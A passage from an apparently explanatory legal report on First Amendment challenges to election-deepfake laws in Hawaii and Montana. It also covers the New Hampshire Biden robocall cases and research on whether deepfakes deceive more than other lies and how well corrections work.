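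However, treating the label as compelled speech does not decide the case. The ban faced strict scrutiny anyway because it was content-based, and the label exception made it less restrictive than an outright ban like Minnesota's. A campaign that labels an opponent's faked confession loses little except the ability to deceive, but a satirist who adds a label may ruin the joke. To decide whether the law was narrow enough, Park compared it with counterspeech, public education and existing laws. She did not consider how much the exception reduced the burden on speakers, or whether a smaller label would have been acceptable.

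The size rule was most burdensome for memes with large captions, because the label had to be as large as the caption. If a picture had no text, the label only had to be readable.

### Two experts and no trial

Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge may grant only if no important fact is in genuine dispute. Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but noted that the studies before her did not appear to confirm the legislature's claim that deepfakes lead to election violence. The remaining issue was whether less restrictive measures would protect elections as well as the ban.

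The state's expert on this issue, Alvarez, has no connection to the defendant in the Supreme Court's *Alvarez* decision. The plaintiffs' expert was Lucas.

Alvarez and Lucas disagreed about whether counterspeech works against deepfakes. Alvarez testified that deepfakes are highly realistic, keep influencing people after a correction and spread too quickly for corrections to work. Lucas replied that all of this is also true of written misinformation, and cited research in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of false posts. Park wrote that, "despite the competing evidence," targeted counterspeech appeared to be a viable alternative.

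Lucas and Alvarez were closer on media literacy. Lucas thought that teaching people to spot false content and improving their political knowledge would probably work better than a ban. Alvarez agreed that these skills make people less likely to believe deepfakes, but thought that building them would take more resources than a ban. Park responded by citing a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency."

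Park also found that Hawaii had offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate. The plaintiffs had pointed to defamation, privacy and copyright claims, and to the state's election fraud statute, which already covers knowingly false information about how, when and where to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state's briefs did not respond directly, and elsewhere the state had conceded that "much of what Act 191 restricts" would be defamation.

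Park's finding on counterspeech is hard to defend at summary judgment, where, as she wrote, a judge does not weigh evidence and must view it in the light most favorable to the side opposing the motion. Whether corrections reach voters in time is a factual question, and two experts gave opposite answers. Both sides had told her that no facts were in dispute, but a party that says so may mean only that the facts its own argument needs are undisputed.

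The better defense of the ruling is that strict scrutiny required Hawaii to show that each plausible alternative would fall short. The state offered nothing to show this for existing laws, so that point needed no trial, and the failure was enough to support the judgment. The literacy finding is weaker than Park suggested. Alvarez agreed that education helps, but not that it helps as much as a ban would, and the state maintained that education would be "less effective."

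Hawaii could reasonably have argued that its existing laws leave gaps, but it did not. Defamation law covers only damaging falsehoods, and the election fraud statute covers a short list of lies, so neither would normally apply to a fake celebrity endorsement that flatters a candidate. A state that documented such gaps, and showed that fact-checks fail in the last days before a vote, could make it much harder for a judge to rule without a trial.

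The plaintiffs also argued that Alvarez had cited Lucas's own research for the finding that a political deepfake deceives people about as well as the same falsehood in text or audio. They compared this with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the games' effects were no different from those of television. Testimony from West, another of the state's experts, somewhat weakens this comparison. West said deepfakes can also lead people to dismiss real recordings, a harm that written lies do not obviously cause.

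### A private message to one person

Park also held, for three reasons, that Act 191 was overbroad, meaning that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its legitimate ones.

The law applied to anything made with "digital technology," a term it did not define. The state had described the term as the use of a data processing tool such as a computer or phone. Park agreed with the plaintiffs that it could cover even minor edits. This is the weakest of her reasons because the conditions in the definition applied together, so cropping or brightening a photo was illegal only if it made a reasonable viewer believe that someone had done something they had not.

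The second reason is stronger. The law defined distribution as conveying information "by any means," and the state's lawyer conceded at the hearing that this included a private message seen by one person. The recipient did not have to be a voter in Hawaii. O'Brien, who sometimes shares altered images by text message, could therefore have committed a crime by sending one to a friend. The state worried that deepfakes also spread through private messages, and they can spread widely through group chats, but the law could have addressed that by requiring wide distribution.

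Park's third reason was the definition of "advertisement," which covered unpaid and noncommercial posts, however few people saw them.

The state answered that the law was limited by its dates and by its requirement of recklessness. Neither limit excluded much, because the ban's nine months are more than twice as long as California's pre-election ban, and satirists know that their images are fake. Park did little of the detailed comparison that *Moody* requires. She accepted that the law could validly apply to defamation and fraud, but concluded that the invalid applications would "consistently outweigh" these. She limited the analysis to the arguments the parties had raised. An appeals court might have asked for more, although her strict scrutiny ruling did not depend on this comparison.

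### Guessing at a "risk"

Park also found the law unconstitutionally vague. AB 2839 had covered fakes "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate, while Hawaii's law required only that the speaker recklessly disregard a "risk" of harm. Park thought this forced speakers to assess the risk themselves without any objective standard. Officials would have to do the same, and she worried that their biases would decide whom they pursued.

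Criminal laws often punish people for disregarding a risk, but the risk is usually of something observable, such as an injury. No one can easily tell whether a joke made a candidate lose votes. O'Brien's image of Trump endorsing Green, for example, would please some voters and repel others. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the state itself called the image "inherently ambiguous."

The clause about "changing the voting behavior of voters" was fairly clear, but like Minnesota's requirement of intent to influence an election, it excluded almost nothing.

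### Whom the ruling binds

Park permanently barred the defendants from enforcing Act 191. Unlike Mendez's final order in California, her order does not protect only the named plaintiffs, and she did not discuss *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court decision against such broad injunctions. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called Park's decision an important victory for satire. Because she held the whole law invalid, the defendants also cannot use it against malicious fakes.

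The defendants were the attorney general, the members of the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecuting attorney. The order does not name prosecutors in Hawaii's other counties, or the candidates and organizations the law allowed to sue. As in California, any of them could in theory still bring a case in state court.

Lawyers for the Campaign Spending Commission told its members that the law was unenforceable and that the time to appeal had passed (Hawaii Campaign Spending Commission, *March 18, 2026 Meeting Summary & Recording*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit will therefore not review Park's reasoning in this case, and her opinion does not bind other judges. The state agreed to pay the plaintiffs $118,237.47 in legal fees and costs if the legislature approves the money in its 2027 session (Alliance Defending Freedom, *Joint Fourth Stipulation to Extend Time to File Bill of Costs*,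 2026).

The ruling has not stopped Hawaii from enforcing its older labeling rules for campaign ads. At the same March meeting, the commission voted to fine a candidate $25 for sending a mailer without a proper advertisement disclaimer.

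## Montana's label rule for AI-altered campaign material (SB 25)

Montana's SB 25 has the same structure as Hawaii's Act 191, a ban that speakers can avoid by adding a label. But it covers much less speech, because it applies only to campaign material that someone pays for or sponsors and exempts satire outright. It also requires a smaller label. It is the only law in these cases under which an official had already opened an investigation of the plaintiffs. On September 16, 2026, Susan Watters, a federal trial judge in Montana, found the law likely unconstitutional. Her order protects only the plaintiffs, a political committee and the former legislator who runs it, so everyone else still had to follow the law in the November election.

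### What the law requires

Montana's Republican legislature passed SB 25, sponsored by Democratic state senator Janet Ellis. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on May 8, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, and it took effect that October.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) defines a deepfake as AI-generated content or "synthetic media" that depicts a candidate or party, with intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". The content must also lead a reasonable person either to think it shows someone saying or doing something that did not happen, or to get a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of someone's appearance, actions or speech than they would from the original. Officeholders count as candidates.

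The ban applies to people and groups "working in an official election capacity", a phrase the law does not define. Within 60 days of the start of voting, they may not pay for or sponsor an election message that they knew or should have known was a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to violate than California's or Hawaii's. News reports describe the period as 60 days before the election, but it starts earlier if absentee ballots count as voting.

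SB 25 allows deepfakes that carry a label. The label must state that AI has "significantly edited" the material and that the material depicts speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In print, the label must be in bold type of at least 12 points. In a video, it must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height. In audio, it must last at least eight seconds, at the beginning or the end. California and Hawaii had tied the label's size to the largest text in the video, so the label could fill the screen.

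Montana's label can also be inaccurate, because the law's definition of "synthetic media" includes images altered with any digital tool. A committee that edited a photograph by hand would have to tell voters that AI had done it.

The law exempts satire and parody without defining either. It also exempts news coverage that acknowledges the material may be fake, broadcasters paid to run an ad, and online services that carry other people's content.

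A candidate, or the party representing the candidate, can sue for a court order and attorney's fees, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. The statute seems to allow damages only when the plaintiff proves actual harm, though Bartel's lawyers say a plaintiff can collect up to $10,000 without proving loss.

Complaints can also go to the Commissioner of Political Practices, who enforces Montana's campaign laws. If the commissioner finds a complaint justified, the violator faces civil penalties. The commissioner must refer a second finding for misdemeanor prosecution, with up to six months in jail, and a third for felony prosecution, with up to two years in prison.

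### The pride flags and the gas pump

Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, runs Accountability in State Government, a committee that mails voters criticism of lawmakers' records. *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) describes three of its mailers from the 2026 primary season, none of which carried the SB 25 label. Two showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins, to comment on legislation they had supported. The third showed a candidate holding a gas pump with dollar bills pouring from the nozzle and a price of an "Arm" and a "Leg", because the candidate had voted for a higher gas tax.

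Three candidates complained to the commissioner, Chris Gallus. He sent the committee letters saying he was investigating and setting a deadline for its response, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on the lawsuit tracker AI Challenge Watch. Bartel and the committee sued on May 6, naming Gallus, Attorney General Austin Knudsen and the Lewis and Clark County attorney as defendants.

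Bartel had reason to worry about three complaints at once, because if Gallus had found all of them justified, the law would apparently have required him to refer the third for felony prosecution.

Some of the mailers were more likely to fool voters than others. Nobody takes a price of an arm and a leg literally, but politicians do hold pride flags, so a Republican primary voter could have believed that picture. Ellis pointed out that the mailers "started with a real image of the candidates", according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Bartel said he meant to comment on votes, not to persuade anyone that the candidates had posed that way. If so, a short note that the picture was altered would have done little harm to his message, which is the best argument for a label rule. The label Montana required would have done more harm,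 because it could also make readers doubt his claims about the votes.

### Why dropping the complaints did not end the case

On August 20, the day before the hearing on a preliminary injunction, Gallus filed a declaration saying that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. He wrote that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticize voting records, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The institute represents Bartel alongside Monforton, and also represents Kohls.

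The state had argued that the mailers "clearly" fit the satire exemption and that the law therefore did not threaten Bartel. Kohls had lost to a similar argument in Minnesota. Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, answered that the state had to borrow its definitions of satire and parody from copyright law, and that the sitting legislators who complained had evidently read the exemption differently. Bartel also refused to label his mailers, whereas Kohls had labeled his videos.

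Watters held that the plaintiffs had standing and that Gallus's promise did not make the case moot. She found the plaintiffs' fear of enforcement legitimate because of the primary-season complaints and Gallus's response to them (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

That result fits the general rule that a defendant cannot end a lawsuit by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct unless it is clear the conduct will not resume. Gallus had addressed only three past mailers, and Bartel planned more for the fall. Candidates could file new complaints or sue Bartel themselves, and the judge in such a suit would not have to accept Gallus's view of what counts as satire.

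Knudsen also argued that Bartel had waited too long to ask for an injunction. Bartel's lawyers replied that he had no reason to ask earlier because he planned no more such mailers until the general election. They also cited Ninth Circuit precedent that makes judges reluctant to deny relief in speech cases for delay alone. In Minnesota, Franson was denied an injunction because she had waited 16 months, but the Ninth Circuit is more lenient about delay, and Bartel asked for an injunction about ten weeks after suing. AI Challenge Watch reports that Watters thought the harm to the plaintiffs and the public interest both favored an injunction once there was a serious First Amendment question.

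### Whether the law covered only unfavorable fakes

Watters held that SB 25 was both content-based and viewpoint-based, as Mendez had held of California's AB 2839. SB 25 was clearly content-based because it applied only to depictions of candidates and parties, and because an official had to examine the message to see whether it broke the law.

Whether SB 25 discriminates by viewpoint is a closer question. Bartel's lawyers argued that the law allowed flattering fakes, such as images of Donald Trump playing professional football, but not an image of him in a fascist's uniform. MediaPost likewise described SB 25 as a rule for negative ads. The bill's findings cite "false, negative portrayals" as a problem, and the lawyers quote a legislator who said in committee that the bill would let members defend their honor.

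But the definition also covers content meant to "otherwise deceive a voter". A candidate's fake video of himself rescuing a child, made to fool voters, would seem to fit those words. According to Monforton and Schulman, Knudsen did not dispute that the law discriminated by viewpoint, so Watters may not have had to consider this reading.

Even on that reading, the law probably treated critical and flattering fakes differently. Intent to injure a candidate's reputation could be enough for a critical fake to meet the definition, while a flattering fake counted only if its maker meant to deceive. The state's best argument for neutrality would have been that the word "otherwise" implies the injury must also come through deception, which would make the two standards equal, but the state apparently did not argue this.

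### Why a rule that only required a label still failed

Ellis defended SB 25 to KTVQ, saying, "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure." Knudsen compared the label to the sponsor disclosures that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*. Watters nevertheless applied strict scrutiny. She accepted that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to serve it.

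The state had a better case for narrow tailoring than California or Hawaii. SB 25 left ordinary unpaid posts alone, applied for weeks rather than many months, and let satirists publish without a label. It did not let viewers sue for damages. But three features made it broader than it first appears:

- A speaker could break the law through carelessness.
- Nobody had to show that the fake was likely to hurt a candidate or change a vote.
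- A repeated failure to add a label could lead to prison.

Bartel's lawyers also attacked the evidence behind the law. Ellis had told a Senate committee that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana". An expert mentioned technology companies' efforts to label fakes to the legislature, but legislators did not discuss whether those efforts might be enough. A legislature can reasonably act before a problem arrives, but under strict scrutiny it needs evidence that the problem is real. The experience of other states could have supplied some.

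Their alternatives were counterspeech, existing claims such as defamation, public education, and Montana's law against interfering with voters. The voter-interference law is a poor substitute because it covers force, threats and undue influence, not fake photographs. Counterspeech is a better alternative for mailers sent weeks before a vote. The lawyers noted that Knudsen had said reasonable people can usually tell whether something is a deepfake. He was defending the law's clarity, but it is hard to argue both that voters can spot fakes and that corrections will not work.

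The lawyers' most specific objection was to the label's wording. Bartel's planned material included the claim that State Senator Dunwell "voted to raise the gas tax", beside which the law would have required a label stating that the ad "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". A reader could easily conclude that the claim about the vote was false. A legislature could fix this with a label that refers only to the picture. They also complained that the eight-second spoken label could take up more than half of a short radio ad. That is true of a 15-second ad, but the label would take up about a quarter of a 30-second one.

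Bartel also challenged the law as vague. An investigator from the commissioner's office had testified that the office would probably need outside experts to tell whether AI had made an ad. AI Challenge Watch reports holdings based on free speech but none based on vagueness.

### Would a neutral version have survived?

No court has ruled on a version of SB 25 that clearly covers flattering fakes, but such a version would probably still have failed before Watters. She found that the law failed strict scrutiny, which applies to every content-based law, even one that doesn't favor a side. Hawaii's law also covered flattering fakes, and it still lost in court.

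Neutrality is less useful to states after the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Imperial Sovereign Court v. Knudsen* (2026), a challenge to Montana's restrictions on drag performances. The court held that a content-based law that fails strict scrutiny is "facially invalid and cannot be enforced against anyone" (quoted in Monforton and Schulman). A judge then need not make the comparison that *Moody* seemed to require between the law's valid and invalid applications. For federal judges in California, Hawaii and Montana, the ruling removes the doubt that had led Park to make that comparison.

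Neutrality would help the state only if it led a court to apply a less strict test. A short, accurate label on every realistic fake in a paid ad, whichever candidate it helped, would look more like the "paid for by" line that Knudsen invoked. SB 25 was poorly suited to that argument because it singled out attacks on candidates and carried prison terms.

### Why the order protected only the plaintiffs

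Bartel had asked Watters to block the law entirely or, failing that, to block its enforcement against him and his committee. She granted only the narrower order, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025).

That case concerned President Trump's executive order limiting birthright citizenship, which several federal judges had blocked nationwide. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the order was constitutional. It held, six to three, that Congress has probably never given federal courts the power to issue such universal injunctions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the Judiciary Act of 1789 let federal courts grant only the kinds of remedies that English courts of equity had traditionally granted, which protected the parties to a case. A judge may give each plaintiff complete relief, even if that also benefits others, but may not go further to protect people outside the case. People in the same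 position can still try to sue together as a class. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could keep enforcing an unlawful policy against anyone who had not sued.

*CASA* involved a federal policy, but its reasoning concerns the power of federal judges, so it also limits orders against state laws. Combined with *Imperial Sovereign Court*, this has the odd result that a judge can rule for two plaintiffs because a law is invalid against everyone, yet issue an injunction that protects only those two.

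Bartel had an argument for broader relief. He said he also wanted to see other people's AI-made political commentary, which the law discouraged them from publishing. Complete relief for that injury might require protecting those speakers too. But if courts widely accepted this argument, almost any reader could obtain the kind of universal injunction that *CASA* forbids.

### The November election and afterward

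The order let Bartel's committee run the ads it had planned in legislative races without the label. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, reported that voters could see more AI in campaign ads as a result. But the order applied only to that committee and its organizer. A rival committee that mailed an identical picture still needed the label unless the picture was satire. If Bartel's committee attacked a candidate with an unlabeled fake, the candidate would have had to label a fake made in reply.

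Other speakers could still cite Watters's opinion in their own lawsuits, or point to Gallus's reading of satire if someone complained about similarly exaggerated images. But neither argument was guaranteed to succeed, and a campaign that received a complaint in October would have had little time to get its own injunction.

As in California and Hawaii, the order restrains officials but not candidates, who can also sue under the law, so a candidate could in principle still have taken Bartel to state court.

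Montana does not appear to have appealed. The legislature next meets in January 2027 and could rewrite the label, the intent requirement or the penalties before Watters issues a final judgment.

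## The New Hampshire robocall and the alternatives courts prefer

Judges Mendez and Park both named counterspeech and existing laws as less restrictive ways to address election deepfakes. The robocall that imitated Joe Biden before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary is a good test of those alternatives. Its maker admitted what he had done, at least seven existing laws arguably applied, and federal regulators, state prosecutors and private plaintiffs all pursued him. Corrections started the same evening, but the first legal penalty came seven months later, and the robocall's maker has refused to pay the penalty against him.

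### About 9,600 calls in an hour

The fullest account is in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script and had an acquaintance turn it into audio with voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. The acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, received $150. The fake Biden voice told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and said their votes would matter then, "not this Tuesday."

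Kramer made the calls appear to come from a former state Democratic chair who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden because he was not on the ballot. On Sunday, January 21, two days before the vote, a calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

The former chair got the first callback from a confused recipient at 6:17 p.m. and spent the next day correcting the message. Reporters covered the fake on Monday, and the White House confirmed that Biden had not recorded it. Three voters who later sued had recognized the call as fake, and all three voted. Their responses are weak evidence of how the thousands of other recipients reacted, and no official proceeding established how many people stayed home.

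The legal responses came later:

| Date | Response | Time after the primary |
|---|---|---|
| February 6, 2024 | Regulators order the carrier and a calling company to stop | 2 weeks |
| May 23, 2024 | New Hampshire announces criminal charges | 4 months |
| August 21, 2024 | The carrier settles for $1 million | 7 months |
| September 2024 | The FCC fines Kramer $6 million | 8 months |
| June 13, 2025 | A jury acquits Kramer | Nearly 17 months |
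| November 21, 2025 | A federal judge orders Kramer to pay three voters | 22 months |

### The telephone-law penalties

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. It started with $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

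Kramer violated the Act by using a false phone number. The FCC noted in its order that the violation does not depend on what the caller says, so officials enforcing the Act don't have to decide whether a message hurts a candidate. That makes the Act much easier to defend than a deepfake law. The FCC still used the message as evidence, citing the cloned voice and the advice to "save" a vote as proof that Kramer meant to defraud voters.

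The FCC did not have to show that anyone relied on the lie, either. When California compared AB 2839 to a fraud law, Mendez counted its lack of a reliance requirement against it. A law aimed at a deceptive act, such as faking a phone number, may not need that requirement.

The Justice Department would have to sue Kramer to enforce the fine. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court held that an FCC fine does not bind anyone until the department wins a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The department has five years from the date of the fine to sue, or until September 2029, and does not appear to have done so yet. It has sued to collect such a fine before, seeking more than $9.9 million from a Montana man over nearly 5,000 calls with false caller ID.

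Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put many of the calls on the phone network, was an easier target. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty because Lingo had broken the rules that require carriers to vouch for caller ID. Lingo settled for $1 million, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), and agreed to verify its customers' identities and give its highest level of assurance only to calls from numbers it supplied.

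The FCC also quickly adapted an old law, confirming on February 8, 2024, that the federal limits on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. But all of this depended on Kramer using the telephone. If he had posted the same audio on X, there would have been no false caller ID to punish and no carrier to fine, and Section 230 would probably have protected the platform.

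### The criminal trial

The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with one felony count of voter suppression and one misdemeanor count of impersonating a candidate for each of 13 residents who received the call. Eleven counts of each charge remained at the verdict. The jury acquitted him of all of them, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported.

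Juries do not explain their verdicts, but the defense had unusual facts. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the primary calendar, so Kramer argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll and the voter suppression law did not apply. His lawyers also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI and called the stunt "my one good deed this year," according to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

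A deepfake law might have closed part of that gap. Minnesota's law covers a deepfake of any individual, so it would not have mattered whether Biden was a candidate. But prosecutors there must prove intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and a jury that saw the primary as a straw poll might still have acquitted.

Another statute also seems unlikely to have deterred Kramer, who faced decades in prison under the laws the state already had.

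### The League of Women Voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that encourages voting, and the three voters sued Kramer and three companies in March 2024. Later that year, a magistrate judge, Talesha Saint-Marc, recommended denying a preliminary injunction. The companies later settled. Two of them, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting, acknowledged in a consent judgment that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" (League of Women Voters, 2025).

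Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. Saint-Marc set out what followed from them in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). She concluded that Kramer had broken four laws:

- Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, which bars intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or trying to.
- The federal law on artificial and prerecorded calls.
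- A New Hampshire law that requires recorded political messages to say who is behind them and who is paying.
- A New Hampshire law against misrepresenting the origin of a political call.

In November the district judge ordered Kramer to pay each of the three voters $7,500, which was $2,500 in damages tripled because he had acted knowingly. The judge also barred him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the $22,500 or the FCC fine (*Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*).

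Saint-Marc had recommended that the ban cover automated election calls with a recording that convincingly misrepresents what someone said, unless that person consented. For Kramer, that amounts to a small election deepfake law. Saint-Marc cited *Trump v. CASA* to justify a nationwide order and reasoned that the national League needed protection in every state.

The judgment is a weak precedent because nobody was contesting the case by the end. Courts disagree about whether private people can sue under section 11(b), and Saint-Marc assumed that they can without deciding the question. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), which filed a brief opposing the League, argued that Congress wrote the provision to stop "racist political violence," not to police political messages. The state-law and telephone claims do not have that problem. They did not require proof that the call frightened or fooled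 anyone, and they would have supported the damages on their own.

### Lies about how to vote after *Mackey*

Mendez suggested that a state could punish false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. The best-known federal prosecution of that kind was of Douglass Mackey, who ran a popular pro-Trump Twitter account. In the first two days of November 2016, he shared three images claiming that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to injure citizens in their right to vote, and a judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. But in July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ordered his acquittal in *United States v. Mackey* (2025).

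The statute, a federal civil rights law known as section 241, covers only conspiracies. The government agreed that Mackey would not have violated it by posting the images on his own. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he joined a plan made in private Twitter groups, but they had no good evidence that he saw the relevant messages. One group received more than 600 messages a day, and only 12 concerned the scheme. Mackey said he found the images on the message board 4chan, and the government did not dispute that he downloaded two of them from there.

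The court assumed without deciding that section 241 can apply to lies about voting procedure, so the ruling neither protects such lies nor confirms that federal law bans them. In practice, the statute does not cover someone who posts such lies alone, however many people see the post.

Counterspeech worked better than the prosecution. The Clinton campaign learned of the images before Mackey posted his and contacted its text-messaging provider. By November 2, anyone who texted the number got an automatic reply that the ad had nothing to do with the campaign. About 98 percent of the roughly 5,000 people who texted received this warning. The government did not show that Mackey's posts had kept anyone from voting, and it did not charge him until 2021.

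A correction could reach the people fooled by the New Hampshire robocall because the fake message told them to contact a number whose operator was able to answer. Few corrections can be targeted this precisely, since people fooled by a fake video don't identify themselves.

Some states have written simpler laws that cover a single speaker. But even under a narrow law about voting procedure, a statement's meaning can be disputed. "Save your vote for the November election" could be a false claim that people may vote only once, as the FCC concluded, or bad advice about when voting matters most. Minnesota's law against lies about voting has already faced difficulty at the Eighth Circuit.

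### What a candidate would have to prove

Judges mention defamation more than any other existing claim. A candidate must prove harm to reputation and show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the content was false or was reckless about whether it was. Knowledge is easy to prove against the person who made a deepfake, if the candidate can find them, but much harder to prove against someone who reposted it.

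Defamation law probably would not cover the Biden call, because telling Democrats to stay home was harmful but did not damage Biden's reputation in the sense the law requires.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI-generated attack ad is deception or mockery. During the 2026 Senate race in Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six videos with AI-generated content mocking the Democratic candidate, James Talarico. In one, a lifelike imitation of Talarico credits someone with helping him "reckon with my whiteness, my masculinity," according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Talarico could argue that viewers would believe he had said it. The group could answer that the scene is obvious mockery, and a court would need time to decide.

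Timing is the bigger obstacle. American courts traditionally refuse to stop an allegedly defamatory statement before a trial has found it false, because an earlier order would be a prior restraint. A candidate who sues in October can therefore expect, at most, damages long after the election.

Claims over the use of a person's voice or image offer little help against election deepfakes. They mostly concern commercial exploitation, such as an unauthorized product endorsement, and courts give wide protection to political commentary. California's statute on these claims does not require consent to use someone's likeness in a political campaign. Mendez listed invasion of privacy among the existing remedies without mentioning that exemption. A false light claim, a form of invasion of privacy that many states recognize, covers highly offensive false portrayals, but it is about as slow and difficult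 as a defamation claim.

Copyright offers the quickest relief because, to keep their legal protection, platforms usually remove material promptly after a valid notice. But the candidate often does not own the copyright in the original footage, and a wholly synthetic video may copy no footage at all. Parodists can also claim fair use.

A state therefore has a good argument that these claims do not provide relief before a vote. That argument gives weaker support to a deepfake statute that relies on ordinary lawsuits and prosecutions, which would also be slow. A law that guaranteed a court hearing within days would address the delay better, but judges would have to rule on political speech in a hurry.

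### Do deepfakes deceive more than other lies?

Christopher Lucas, the challengers' expert in Hawaii, had studied this question with Soubhik Barari and Kevin Munger in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). In two online experiments with more than 5,700 Americans, some participants saw a fabricated video about a politician's scandal, while others got the same story as audio or text. Up to about half of viewers believed the video, but the audio and text versions fooled people about as often.

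*The Minimal Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg et al., 2021) reports a similar pattern in a broader comparison, based on two experiments with 7,609 Americans. People were somewhat more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video changed their attitudes only slightly more than a written version did.

A deepfake can still hurt its target. Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed 278 Dutch participants either a real clip of a Christian Democratic politician or a faked one in which he appeared to joke about the crucifixion. Those who saw the fake thought less of the politician but no less of his party.

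Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) found a different kind of harm when they showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake Barack Obama video. The deceptive versions were no more likely to fool people than the version that revealed the trick, but they left more people unsure, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. This fits the testimony of Jevin West, a witness for Minnesota and Hawaii, that fakes can make people doubt real recordings.

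These findings support the argument the Hawaii challengers drew from Lucas's work, but they do not show that deepfakes are harmless, because a lie that fools half its audience is a serious problem in any format. Most of the experiments also used fakes that are crude by 2026 standards, and seeing a fake once in a survey is unlike getting a phone call that seems to come from a local party leader.

### How well corrections work

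The challengers' expert in California pointed to X's Community Notes, which X displays only if people with differing views rate them as helpful. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tracked about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes and estimated how each post would have spread without a note. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by almost half compared with that estimate. Over a post's lifetime, the reduction was only about a tenth, because most of the spreading happened before the note appeared.

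Many posts on X never get a visible note, even when users have written an accurate one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online misinformation and has often criticized X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had written accurate notes. On 209 of them, X was not showing the note to all users, and those posts had about 2.2 billion views. The group chose posts it considered misleading, so the figure does not describe the system as a whole.

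The same expert also cited the chatbot Grok. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. Chatbots may therefore be of little use for deciding whether a clip is real, even if they can help check a claim about voting machines.

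Media literacy, which Park accepted as another alternative, has measurable but limited effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested short tips on spotting false news in the United States and India. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by about 27 percent. The gain was smaller in a highly educated Indian sample, and there was none in a sample from a rural part of northern India. The study tested only headlines, and the tips may not help people recognize a convincing voice clone.

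The evidence does not support a general finding that fact-checks and education work as well as a ban, though Park may still have been right that Hawaii failed to prove its case. Corrections seem to work reasonably well when a fake circulates publicly for days, but poorly when most people see it in the first few hours. Community Notes also cannot correct a phone call, a text message or a mailer.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

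Many people expected 2024 to be the "first AI election," according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024). They judged that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Fact-checkers can miss good fakes, so that figure is a minimum.

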